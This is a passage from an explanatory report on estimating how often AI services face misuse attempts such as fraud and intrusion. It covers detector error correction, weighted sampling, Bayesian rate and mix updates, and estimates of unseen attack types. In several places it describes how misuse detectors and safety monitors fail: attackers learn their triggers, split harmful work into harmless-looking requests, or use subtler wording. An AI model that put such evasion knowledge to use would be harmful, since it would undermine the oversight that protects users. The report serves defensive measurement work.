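Suppose that this detector reads 10 million conversations and labels 4,900 as fraud and 9,600 as intrusion. Intrusion seems to be about twice as common. However, the innocent column implies about 2,000 false fraud flags and 8,000 false intrusion flags, many of them perhaps from security professionals doing authorised work. Subtracting these leaves 2,900 and 1,600 flags for real attempts. If F is the true number of fraud attempts and I the true number of intrusion attempts, then

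0.70 × F + 0.05 × I = 2,900

0.10 × F + 0.60 × I = 1,600

The solution is 4,000 fraud attempts and 2,000 intrusion attempts, so fraud is in fact twice as common. With more categories, the analyst writes q = Mp, where M is the matrix, q is the vector of label shares and p is the vector of true shares. Inverting the matrix gives p = M⁻¹q. For a single category, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula.

The method works badly when two columns of the matrix are nearly alike, because the labels then barely distinguish those categories and small errors in the matrix cause large changes in the estimate. The one-category version has the same weakness when sensitivity is close to the false positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its uncertainty can increase sharply.

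### Weighted sampling

*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a paper on finding expressions of grievance in text, explains that a random sample of all items measures prevalence, a sample of flagged items measures precision, and a sample of unflagged items shows what the detector missed. But if reviewers in the invented month read 3,000 conversations chosen at random, they would find only about two misuse attempts, too few for a useful estimate.

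Analysts can find more misuse by using probability sampling. The analyst gives risky conversations a higher chance of selection, gives every conversation some chance, and records those chances. Each reviewed conversation is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, which corrects the bias towards risky ones. In the table, reviewers read 1,000 conversations from each of three groups, which the analyst formed using the detector's risk score.

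| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Attempts found | Each one stands for | Estimated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15,000 | 1,000 | 334 | 15 | 5,010 |
| High score but not flagged | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Low score | 9,885,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 9,885 | 0 |

The estimated total is 6,010, which is close to the true figure and doesn't depend on any earlier measurement of sensitivity. The estimate is weakest in the last row, where finding nothing in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%, or 30,000 attempts. If the reviewers had found a single attempt there, the estimated total would have been almost 16,000. The provider therefore has to review many more than 1,000 low-scoring conversations. It also has to select the sample before it deletes those conversations, which may be soon if it stores only flagged traffic.

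Analysts can also combine a human-labelled random sample with the detector's output through prediction-powered inference. They take the flagged share of all conversations and subtract the detector's average error in the sample. If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 100 false flags and 12 misses, the detector overcounts by 88 in 100,000, and the estimate is 0.150% − 0.088%, or 0.062%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this method gives less variable estimates than the Rogan-Gladen formula does with the same human labels. But the sample has to come from the traffic being measured, so the provider must keep paying for new labels.

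### How Pinterest measures rare violations

The image-sharing service Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of that day's views went to content that broke a particular policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

The system first weights each item by its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, and a small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. It then draws a random sample in proportion to the weights. In three policy areas for which the paper gives figures, the daily samples contain 10,000 to 100,000 items.

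A multimodal large language model (LLM) labels each sampled item, using a description of the policy and a prompt that experts have reviewed. The system then divides each item's views by its probability of being sampled. To get the prevalence, it divides the total for violating items by the total for all sampled items, and it publishes the result with a 95% confidence interval. If the weekly figure moves by more than chance would explain, the system alerts a staff member, and the team relabels the same items before accepting that the change is real.

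Pinterest compares the LLM's measurements with the majority vote of three human reviewers before using it for a policy. Once the LLM is in use, people check a random part of each daily sample to estimate its sensitivity and false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues draw these checks from the same weighted sample because the LLM may make more mistakes on risky or popular items, in which case a more convenient test set would give the wrong error rates.

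Adding the risk score to the sampling weights made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples as weighting by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But relying too heavily on the score widened the interval. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled carried very large weights in the estimate. When they made the score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

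Dobi and colleagues found that when violations are rare, the LLM's false positives matter more than its misses. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the LLM has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is about 90% too high. Cutting the sensitivity to 50% would still leave it about 50% too high. Misses can at most reduce the measured prevalence to zero, but false positives can raise it to many times the true figure. If only 0.01% of views went to violating content and the sensitivity were still 90%, the measured prevalence would be almost 11 times the true one.

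For this reason, Pinterest adjusts its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. It normally reports the uncorrected prevalence, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or the LLM's bias becomes large enough to look like a real trend. In the invented month above, the false positive rate was two thirds of the flagged share, so an AI provider in that position would always need the correction. Pinterest keeps its absolute figures secret, so outsiders cannot judge how large its corrections would be.

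An AI provider could copy most of this system but leave out the number of views, because each conversation counts once. As in the simulation with a less accurate score, attackers who learn to get low risk scores would make the estimate less precise but not biased, as long as the reviewer or LLM that labels the sample still recognises their attempts. Reweighting doesn't help if attackers can fool the labeller too.

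### Where the correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the attempts a detector caught to estimate how many it missed. If the detector flags nothing, the formula gives a prevalence of zero when the false positive rate is zero, and a negative prevalence when the rate is higher. The flags would be the same whether the service had no misuse or had misuse that the detector can't detect.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this problem in tests of an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge assessed the agent's conversations, and an automatic quality gate decided which ones failed. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but human review found 23 distinct defects. The researchers conclude that no adjustment to a reported failure rate of zero could have revealed them.

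The judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them because its programmers had set it to respond only to technical failures and a few fixed checks. A provider should therefore store its classifiers' raw scores and comments as well as the final flags. Human reviewers miss defects too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were over real defects that one had missed.

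A more common failure is to use a sensitivity that no longer applies. Tuzhykov found that, even without any adaptation by attackers, the commercial service caught 94% of harmful messages written by one AI model but only 19 of 28 (68%) from a model that had played no part in creating the main test set. Monitors also miss a larger share of harmful requests when the wording is less blunt, according to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), so a sensitivity measured on blunt requests is too high for subtler ones. Attackers can also split harmful work into requests that look harmless individually. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors that judge each request alone tend to miss these.

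Suppose the invented service again faces 6,260 attempts the next month, but attackers have learned what triggers the detector, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40%. The detector now catches about 2,500 attempts instead of 5,000, and total flags fall to 12,500. An analyst who still assumes 80% sensitivity will estimate about 3,130 attempts, half the true number, and may conclude that attackers are giving up. If attempts had also doubled that month, the detector would have caught about 5,000 again and the analyst would have seen no change.

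### Reporting a range

If the current sensitivity is unknown, Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values and excluding combinations that are inconsistent with the data. The table shows the results for the original invented month, with 10 million conversations and 15,000 flags.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate 0.08% | False positive rate 0.10% | False positive rate 0.12% |
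|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7,800 | 5,600 | 3,300 |
| 80% | 8,800 | 6,300 | 3,800 |
| 60% | 11,700 | 8,300 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 17,500 | 12,500 | 7,500 |

The estimates run from 3,300 to 17,500 attempts, but the provider can narrow this range by reading a sample of the flags. If about a third are real, the false positive rate must be close to 0.10%, and only the middle column remains. The provider could then report between 5,600 and 12,500 attempts, assuming its detector catches between 40% and 90% of them. It should also report the roughly 5,000 real attempts among the flags, a minimum that doesn't depend on the sensitivity.

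The provider can take the upper end of the sensitivity range from tests on known attacks. For the lower end, it can ask red-team testers to try to evade the current detector, and use the share of their attempts that the detector catches. Unlike a confidence interval, this range won't narrow as more flags come in, because the flags contain no information about the attempts that the detector missed.

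The provider can also work backwards from a decision to the sensitivity it requires. If its plans are adequate for up to 10,000 attempts a month, then with a false positive rate of 0.10% they remain adequate as long as the sensitivity is above about 50%. Testers may be able to establish that it is above 50% even if they can't say whether it is 60% or 80%.

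## Updating the attack rate and the attack mix with new data

A corrected count covers one past period, and the next count would differ somewhat even if the attackers stayed the same. To estimate the underlying attack rate and attack mix, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to combine the count with earlier information. The Gamma-Poisson model for the rate and the Dirichlet-multinomial model for the mix are standard choices that reduce the update to addition.

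### The attack rate

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is λ (lambda) attempts a week, the probability of exactly y attempts in a week is λ^y × e^(−λ) / y!.

The analyst doesn't know λ and describes beliefs about it with a Gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers whose shape depends on two values, s and r. Its mean is s / r, its standard deviation is √s / r, and its height at λ is proportional to

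λ^(s − 1) × e^(−rλ)

If the provider counts T attempts in n weeks, the likelihood is proportional to

λ^T × e^(−nλ)

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives λ^(s + T − 1) × e^(−(r + n)λ), which has the form of a Gamma distribution, so the posterior is Gamma(s + T, r + n). The analyst adds the number of attempts, T, to s and the number of weeks, n, to r.

In an invented example, an analyst expects 20 attempts a week and gives this guess as much weight as two weeks of records, so the prior is Gamma(40, 2). The provider counts 100 attempts over the next four weeks, which makes the posterior Gamma(140, 6), with a mean of 23.3 attempts a week and a standard deviation of about 2.0. The mean is closer to the observed 25 than to the prior's 20 because the four weeks of records have twice the weight of the guess. Under this model, there is a 95% probability that the rate is between 19.6 and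 27.4.

Next week's count is harder to predict than the rate, because counts vary by chance even when the rate is known. In the example, the 95% range for next week's count is about 14 to 34. A manager deciding how many reviewers to schedule needs this wider range.

The *Conjugate Families* chapter of the statistics textbook *Bayes Rules!* applies the same rule to fraud-related phone calls that one of the book's authors received. The prior was Gamma(10, 2), which has a mean of five calls a day. Over four days, the author received 6, 2, 2 and 1 calls, so the posterior was Gamma(21, 6), with a mean of 3.5. The standard deviation fell from 1.6 to 0.8.

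A provider whose traffic is growing can apply the same rule with exposure measured in millions of conversations instead of weeks. Either way, the calculation uses only the total count and the total exposure, so weekly counts of 25, 25, 25 and 25 give the same posterior as 85, 5, 5 and 5, even though the second series hardly looks like it came from a constant rate.

### The attack mix

The Dirichlet distribution describes beliefs about a set of shares that add up to one. It has one positive number for each category, written α (alpha), which acts as a count of imaginary earlier attempts. To update it, the analyst adds the observed counts to these prior counts. If x is the observed count in a category, the estimated share of that category is

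(α + x) / (sum of all prior counts + sum of all observed counts)

The same formula gives the probability that the next attempt will fall into the category. The table, also invented, shows how reviewers sorted the 100 attempts from the example above.

| Category | Prior count | Observed count | Sum | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 | 60 | 64 | 58% |
| Computer intrusion | 3 | 25 | 28 | 25% |
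| Influence operations | 2 | 10 | 12 | 11% |
| Weapons | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5% |
| Total | 10 | 100 | 110 | 100% (before rounding) |

The prior counts as only ten attempts, so the estimates stay close to the observed shares. The 95% interval is about 49% to 67% for fraud and 2% to 10% for weapons. The weapons interval is narrower in percentage points, but its upper end is five times its lower end. A provider that cares most about weapons therefore knows much less about that category than the table suggests.

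Multiplying the mean rate by the mean share gives an estimate of 13.6 fraud attempts a week. To get a range, the analyst can draw a rate and a share at random from their posteriors, multiply them, and repeat thousands of times. This treats the rate and the mix as independent, but a large fraud campaign would raise both the overall attack rate and fraud's share of attacks.

### When categories overlap

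The Dirichlet-multinomial model requires each attempt to fall into exactly one category. The year of data on banned cyber accounts described earlier doesn't meet this requirement, because the median account used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, 64.7% to obfuscate files or information, 55.9% to collect data from a local system and 54.9% to impair defences. These four shares add up to about 245%.

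A Dirichlet-multinomial model fitted to the four counts would treat the 832 accounts as about 2,030 separate observations. The estimated share for developing attack tools would fall from 69% to 28%, and the intervals would be too narrow.

The share of accounts that used each technique can be estimated separately with a Beta-binomial model, which is the Dirichlet-multinomial model with only two categories: accounts that used the technique and accounts that did not. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and y of n accounts used the technique, the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y), with a mean of (a + y) / (a + b + n).

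Of the 832 accounts, 54 used Claude for lateral movement. Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The posterior is Beta(55, 779), with a mean of 6.6% and a 95% interval of about 5.0% to 8.4%.

This interval covers only the chance variation in a random sample, but Guru and colleagues chose the accounts because they were well documented. If selection had doubled the share, as in the earlier invented example, the true share would be about 3%, outside the interval. Selecting ten times as many accounts in the same way would narrow the interval to about 6% to 7%, which would be even more misleading.

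Pooling the whole year also assumes that the share stayed constant. Guru and colleagues report that later-stage activity remained a small part of the total throughout, but that the growth in higher-risk accounts was concentrated among those using Claude for activities such as lateral movement. If the share was rising, the year's average of 6.6% is too low for the end of the year.

Updating each technique's share separately doesn't show which techniques occur together. An analyst who wants to know how many accounts used at least one of two techniques can't add the two shares, because accounts that used both would be counted twice. The analyst should count the accounts that used at least one directly and give that count its own Beta-binomial update.

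### Campaigns make the Poisson model overconfident

In the Poisson model, attempts are independent, but in practice many start when a campaign begins and stop when it ends. This makes the counts overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution.

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so an analyst can check whether it fits the data by dividing the observed variance by the observed mean. *Malware in the Future?* (2017) found a ratio of 15.29 in 366 weeks of cyber events detected by security analysts, and warns that models based on the Poisson distribution may give incorrect results for such data. With an average of 25 events a week, the standard deviation is 5 under a Poisson distribution but almost 20 with a ratio of 15.29. A week with 60 events would be seven standard deviations above the mean under the Poisson model, but fewer than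 two at the higher variance. An analyst using the Poisson model would therefore mistake ordinary variation for a sharp rise in attacks.

The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variation. If μ is the mean and k is a positive number, its variance is

μ + μ² / k

A large k makes the negative binomial distribution almost identical to the Poisson distribution, and a small k means that counts vary widely. In the example with 25 events a week, k is about 1.75.

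In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) compared several distributions with the daily number of publicly reported data breaches in the United States. The Poisson distribution fitted very badly (P = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the data did not differ significantly from a negative binomial (P = 0.99). The researchers think the most likely explanation is that different groups attacking different organisations cause breaches at different rates, because combining Poisson processes with varying rates can produce a negative binomial. They also suggest that companies may announce breaches on Fridays or before holidays to attract less attention, in which case some of the clustering would come from the timing of announcements.

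Clustering is not evidence that attackers are strategic, because accidental breaches, such as those caused by lost laptops, also followed a negative binomial distribution in the same study.

The Gamma-Poisson model's forecast for next week's count is also a negative binomial, but its extra variance comes from the analyst's uncertainty about a single constant rate, so it shrinks as data accumulate. In the invented example, the forecast has a k of 140, so it is almost as narrow as a Poisson distribution. Real variation from week to week doesn't shrink, and the analyst needs a longer series to estimate it because four weekly counts give little information about k.

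If investigators can link attempts to actors, the analyst can count campaigns instead. Suppose the 100 attempts in the invented example came from ten campaigns of ten attempts each. With a prior of Gamma(4, 2), which has a mean of two new campaigns a week, the posterior is Gamma(14, 6). Its mean is 2.33 campaigns a week, which again gives 23.3 attempts a week.

| Unit counted | Posterior | Attempts per week | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
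|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Gamma(140, 6) | 23.3 | 2.0 | 20–27 |
| Campaigns of ten attempts | Gamma(14, 6) | 23.3 | 6.2 | 13–37 |

The second interval is more than three times as wide, although both rows use the same log. It is still too narrow if campaigns vary in size. If nine campaigns had made four attempts each and one had made 64, next month's total would depend mostly on whether another large campaign appeared.

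Updating the attack mix also requires counting actors rather than attempts. Suppose three actors made the 60 fraud attempts, four made the 25 intrusion attempts, two made the ten influence attempts and one made the five weapons attempts. Adding these actor counts to the prior counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives sums of 7, 7, 4 and 2. Fraud and intrusion then each account for an estimated 35% of actors, and the small sums produce suitably wide intervals.

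Even a negative binomial model may not fit attack data well. *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (2012) examined attacks in Indonesia and Timor-Leste between 1994 and 2007. The negative binomial captured the days with many attacks better than the Poisson did, but it predicted too few days with exactly one attack and too many with two or three. Modeling each day's count separately also ignores the order of the days, and attack days appeared to cluster. The study therefore used a model in which recent attacks raise the probability of another.

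Models of this kind, known as Hawkes processes, are also common in research on cyberattacks. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites earlier research in which Hawkes processes described data breaches more realistically than Poisson models. But attacks may also cluster because many attackers react to the same event. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) added the publication of software vulnerabilities to such a model. Accounting for these publications could halve the estimate of how much attacks trigger further attacks.

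The difference affects how many attempts a provider should expect to prevent by blocking one early. If each attempt triggers 0.5 more on average, blocking one prevents two in total, counting the blocked attempt itself (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each triggers only 0.25 more, the total is about 1.33. A provider that ignores outside causes, such as press coverage of a new way to misuse models, may overestimate how many attempts each one triggers and so expect too much from early blocking.

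### Choosing a prior

The prior needs both a best guess and a weight. The three priors below all have a mean of 20 attempts a week, and we update each with the same 100 attempts observed over four weeks.

| Prior | Weight in weeks of data | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| Gamma(40, 2) | 2 | 23.3 | 2.0 |
| Gamma(400, 20) | 20 | 20.8 | 0.9 |

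An analyst who finds it hard to express a prior as weeks of data can start from a plausible range instead. For the phone calls, the textbook's author guessed about five a day and considered two to seven reasonable. The author set s to five times r, which fixes the mean at five, then plotted different values and chose Gamma(10, 2). An analyst who can state a mean m and a standard deviation d can calculate s = m² / d² and r = m / d² directly.

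Investigators can check a prior by calculating the weekly counts it implies. Under Gamma(40, 2), about 95% of weekly counts should fall between 10 and 32. If the investigators think a week with 60 attempts is quite possible, either the prior is too narrow or the model needs to allow for campaigns.

Records from an earlier product are a natural source for a prior, but they should rarely count in full. Fifty weeks at 20 attempts a week would give Gamma(1000, 50), and four weeks at 25 would move the mean only to 20.4. Gamma(40, 2) keeps the old average but gives it the weight of two weeks. How far to reduce the weight depends on how similar the analyst thinks the two products' attackers are. (Old data from the same product may also deserve less weight, since attackers change over time.)

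A prior that looks neutral can strongly affect the estimates when there are many categories. Suppose an analyst assigns each of 100 attempts to one main technique, using the 482 techniques that Guru and colleagues observed, and gives each technique a prior count of one. The prior then counts as much as 482 observed attempts. If 60 of the 100 attempts used the same technique, its estimated share would be 61 / 582, or about 10%. If each prior count were 1/482 instead, for a total of one, the estimate would be about 59%.

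The posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the average of the data, as Bayes Rules! points out, even when the prior and the data conflict. If the provider had counted 400 attempts in the four weeks, the posterior would be Gamma(440, 6), with a mean of 73 attempts a week and a 95% interval of about 67 to 80. That interval excludes both the prior mean of 20 and the observed average of 100. An analyst who gets such a result should find out why the prior was wrong before using the posterior.

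When there is plenty of data, the prior matters little. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest got much the same results on data breaches when they tried other reasonable priors. A provider can check this for its own data by repeating the update with two or three priors and reporting how much the answer changes.

### Carrying detector errors into the posterior

The updates above treat the counts as complete. Suppose instead that the 100 attempts are only those the detector flagged and reviewers confirmed, and that the prior also refers to detected attempts. Gamma(140, 6) then describes the rate of detected attempts, and the analyst must divide that rate by the detector's sensitivity to estimate the full attack rate.

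Sensitivity is uncertain too. If the detector caught 40 of 50 test attempts, a uniform prior gives a posterior of Beta(41, 11) for its sensitivity, with a mean of 79%. The analyst can combine the two sources of uncertainty by simulation:

1. Draw a rate of detected attempts from Gamma(140, 6).
2. Draw a sensitivity from Beta(41, 11).
3. Divide the rate by the sensitivity and record the result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

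The results have a mean of about 30 attempts a week and a 95% interval of about 24 to 37. A year of data at the same rate would be enough to estimate the rate of detected attempts to within about 5%. But the rate of all attempts, including undetected ones, would remain uncertain by about 15% in either direction unless the provider also ran more tests of the detector.

This simulation assumes the test attempts resemble real ones. If attackers may have learned to evade the detector, it is clearer to repeat the update for a range of sensitivities, as with the raw counts. The mean is 26 attempts a week at a sensitivity of 90% and 58 at 40%.

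If nobody has reviewed the flags, the model also has to include false alarms, using the same equation for the flagged share as the Rogan-Gladen correction. A Gamma prior allows only positive rates, so the posterior cannot include the negative attempt counts that the correction sometimes produces. For the mix, the analyst can give each column of the confusion matrix its own Dirichlet distribution, based on the test results for that category, and draw a new matrix in each round of the simulation.

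Adding the weights from a weighted sample to a prior count can make the posterior far too precise. In the earlier example, an attempt found in the low-score group would have stood for 9,885 conversations, but it would still have been a single observation.

### Sharing information between products

A provider may offer a chat app, an API and a coding tool, and a new product will have little data of its own. A hierarchical model treats each product's attack rate as a draw from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the products' data. This is a compromise between estimating each product separately, which ignores relevant data from the others, and pooling all the data, which hides real differences between products.

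Suppose the common distribution is Gamma(4, 0.2), with a mean of 20 attempts per million conversations and a standard deviation of 10. Two products have each recorded 50 attempts per million, but one has far more traffic.

| Product | Conversations | Attempts | Observed rate per million | Posterior | Estimated rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coding tool | 0.1 million | 5 | 50 | Gamma(9, 0.3) | 30 |
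| Established chat app | 10 million | 500 | 50 | Gamma(504, 10.2) | 49 |

The estimate for the new tool moves most of the way towards the common mean, because five attempts are weak evidence of an unusual rate. As the tool's traffic grows, the estimate will depend mostly on its own data. A full hierarchical model would also treat the values 4 and 0.2 as uncertain, and with only two or three products, the result would depend heavily on the prior for those values.

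The method also requires the products to be similar enough that data from one is informative about another. Guru and colleagues found some support for this, since accounts limited to the chat interface, the API or coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. But 80% of the actors in the study misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the mix of techniques in the study may be a poor guide to how people misuse a chat app.

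Attackers can also move between products. If a new safeguard shifts 50 attempts from the API to the chat app, the basic hierarchical model treats the drop in one and the rise in the other as unrelated. An analyst who looked only at the API would count the drop as a success.

### The assumption that attackers are non-strategic

The rate calculation assumes a constant rate and independent attempts or campaigns. The mix calculation assumes constant shares and categories that don't overlap. Both rely on a detector whose errors the analyst can estimate. For a provider planning a new safeguard, the most important assumption is that attackers are non-strategic, meaning they don't change their behavior in response to safeguards.

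Neither formula includes the provider's actions. The forecast is 23.3 attempts a week, 58% of them fraud, whether the provider leaves its defences alone or blocks the most common method. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), analysts often ignore attackers' reactions to defences, even at the highest levels of national security.

An adaptive attacker can distort the rate and the mix at the same time. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction is likely to be detected and make several smaller ones instead. If the analyst counts transactions, splitting one fraud into five raises the rate and shrinks the category of large transactions. The update would not show that the same people caused both changes.

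### The same formula in adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) uses the Dirichlet-multinomial formula to forecast what a level-0, or non-strategic, attacker will do. In Banks and colleagues' version, the categories are the attacker's possible actions, and the counts are how many times the attacker has taken each one. The formula gives the defender's probability for each action the attacker might take next. A defender who chooses the best response to this forecast is a level-1 thinker.

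With the invented mix above, suppose a provider can add only one of two safeguards. The first would stop half of all fraud attempts, and the second would stop 90% of intrusion attempts. Out of 100 future attempts, the first should stop about 29 and the second about 23. If all attempts are equally harmful, the provider should choose the first. If an intrusion attempt does twice as much harm as a fraud attempt, the provider should choose the second. Neither calculation accounts for attackers changing their behavior in response to the safeguard.

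One extension, in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), uses the same update but lets the opponent's probabilities depend on the situation and on what both sides did in the previous round. A provider could, for example, keep separate counts for weeks with and without a safeguard. This captures habitual reactions to defences the provider has already tried, but it has no counts for a new defence. It also leaves less data for each estimate. With four categories of attack and two possible defences, there are eight combinations of previous actions, so 100 attempts leave an average of about 12 for each.

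A similar procedure in game theory is called fictitious play. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities for the next round, and plays the best response. Under certain conditions, if all players do this over an unlimited number of rounds, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. As Banks and colleagues explain, ARA uses the procedure for only one player, adds prior information, and works with a small number of rounds. A provider therefore can't rely on the equilibrium result, which requires the attackers to follow the same procedure for a very long time.

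Counting past actions can still work well against a simple opponent. Rios Insua and colleagues simulated repeated games of Chicken, in which each player gains by standing firm if the other gives way, but both lose heavily if neither does. When both players learned only from their own rewards, they did not settle into a good pattern. When one player also forecast the other's moves from their past frequencies, that player reached the outcome it preferred.

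An attacker who knows that the provider uses this approach can exploit it. Suppose there are two methods of attack, A and B, and each week the provider can guard against only one. It chooses the method with the higher count so far, or A if the counts are equal, and learns afterwards which method the attacker used. An attacker who can work out the counts uses the unguarded method every week and always succeeds. Over time the attacker uses A and B about equally often. The formula then gives each method a probability of about 50%, so the provider expects to stop half the attacks but stops none.

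## Allowing for rare and unseen kinds of attack

Bayesian updating never gives a category a probability of zero, because every category starts with a positive prior count. But if the log contains no attempts in a category, the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior. Suppose reviewers sort 600 attempts and find none that target power grids. With a prior count of 1 out of a total of 10, the Dirichlet-multinomial model estimates the category's share at 1/610, or 0.16%. With a prior count of 0.1, the estimate is about a tenth of that. Reviewers can't tell from the log which estimate is right, but they can rule out large shares.

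### What a zero count rules out

If a share p of all attempts targeted power grids, the probability of finding none in n independent attempts would be (1 − p)^n. For small p this is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A share above 3/n would therefore produce none less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the share. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a provider finds none in 600 attempts, the limit is 0.5%, so a provider that faces 1,200 attempts a year can't rule out six a year against power grids.

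In this rule, n is the number of independent trials, which may be far smaller than the number of attempts. If the 600 attempts came from 60 actors who each kept to one kind of target, n is 60 and the limit rises to 5%. Even with 600 independent attempts, the limit rises to about 5% if the detector catches attempts against power grids only a tenth as often as it catches others.

The rule fails altogether if attackers hold a method back. Suppose a group has found a new way to misuse the model and is saving it for the week of an election. The method would be missing from the log after both 600 and 6,000 attempts, while the calculated limit fell from 0.5% to 0.05%. The limit would correctly describe how rarely anyone had used the method so far, but it could not predict how often attackers would use it in election week.

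### The chance that the next attempt is of a new type

To apply the rule of three, the analyst must already have thought of the category. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, working at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, developed a way to estimate the combined probability of all the types that nobody has yet seen. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, describe its history and its relation to Bayesian methods. The estimate is

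chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of attempts)

If 12 types appear exactly once among 600 attempts, the chance that the next attempt is of a new type is about 12/600, or 2%. To see why, imagine that each of the 600 attempts in turn had arrived last. Its type would have been new only if no other attempt in the log shared it, which is true of 12 of the 600.

Good later worked on forecasting how this chance changes as more data come in. Favaro and colleagues explain that the resulting formula becomes unstable once the forecast covers more new observations than the original sample contained. A log of 600 attempts can therefore support a forecast for roughly the next 600, but not for the next 6,000.

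The estimate is also imprecise when new types are rare. According to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, standard results bound the estimate's error at around 1/√n, ignoring some smaller factors. For 600 attempts, that is about four percentage points, twice the estimate. The actual error is often smaller, but more data don't always make it small relative to the true chance. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a new proof that no estimator can achieve this for every distribution of types. Good-Turing becomes accurate in this sense if there are many rare types whose shares shrink slowly, roughly as a power law. If the shares shrink much faster, the true chance could remain several times higher or lower than the estimate however long the log grows.

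Software testers have tried the method on a similar problem. A fuzzer looks for security flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs, and its users want to know what it would find if they ran it for longer. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each kind of program behaviour as a species and tested such estimates on six programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates had fairly low bias, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs.

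*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts, because the probability of finding a given error rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who relied on them might have to test orders of magnitude longer than estimated to reach the intended level of safety. Attackers who learn from refusals would probably also bias a provider's estimate downward.

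Attempts with several labels cause the opposite error. If one elaborate attempt uses 40 techniques that appear nowhere else in the log, the basic formula counts 40 types seen once and raises the estimate by 40/600, or almost seven percentage points. With enough such attempts, the estimated probability can exceed one. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the cases that contain at least one type seen only once, so this attempt would add 1/600. In their tests on real software, this method's median error was a fifth of the basic formula's.

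### Reserving probability for new categories

The Dirichlet process, which the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973, extends the Dirichlet-multinomial model to an unlimited number of categories. A positive number θ (theta) controls how readily new ones appear. After n attempts, the next attempt is of a new type with probability

θ / (θ + n)

and belongs to a known type that has appeared x times with probability x / (θ + n). With θ = 12 and 600 attempts, the chance of a new type is 12/612, or about 2%. The expected number of types keeps growing, but more and more slowly. For θ = 12 it is about 48 after 600 attempts and 75 after 6,000.

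A fixed "other" category can't distinguish one popular new method from many different ones. Suppose "other" has a prior count of 1 out of 10 and contains 12 of the first 600 attempts, and the next 50 attempts all use one new method. The estimated share of "other" rises to 63/660, or 9.5%, just as it would if those attempts had used 50 different methods. Under the Dirichlet process, the first of the 50 attempts creates a category and the other 49 join it. The new method then has an estimated share of 7.6%, and the chance that the next attempt is of yet another new type is 1.8%.

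If the 50 attempts had instead used 50 different new methods, the Dirichlet process would still put the chance of another new type at 1.8%, unless the analyst also revised θ. *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* (2015) criticises this as too restrictive and argues that the probability should also depend on how many types the sample contains. Favaro and colleagues use a model that does this. If k is the number of types so far and σ (sigma) is a number between 0 and 1, the chance of a new type is

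(θ + σk) / (θ + n)

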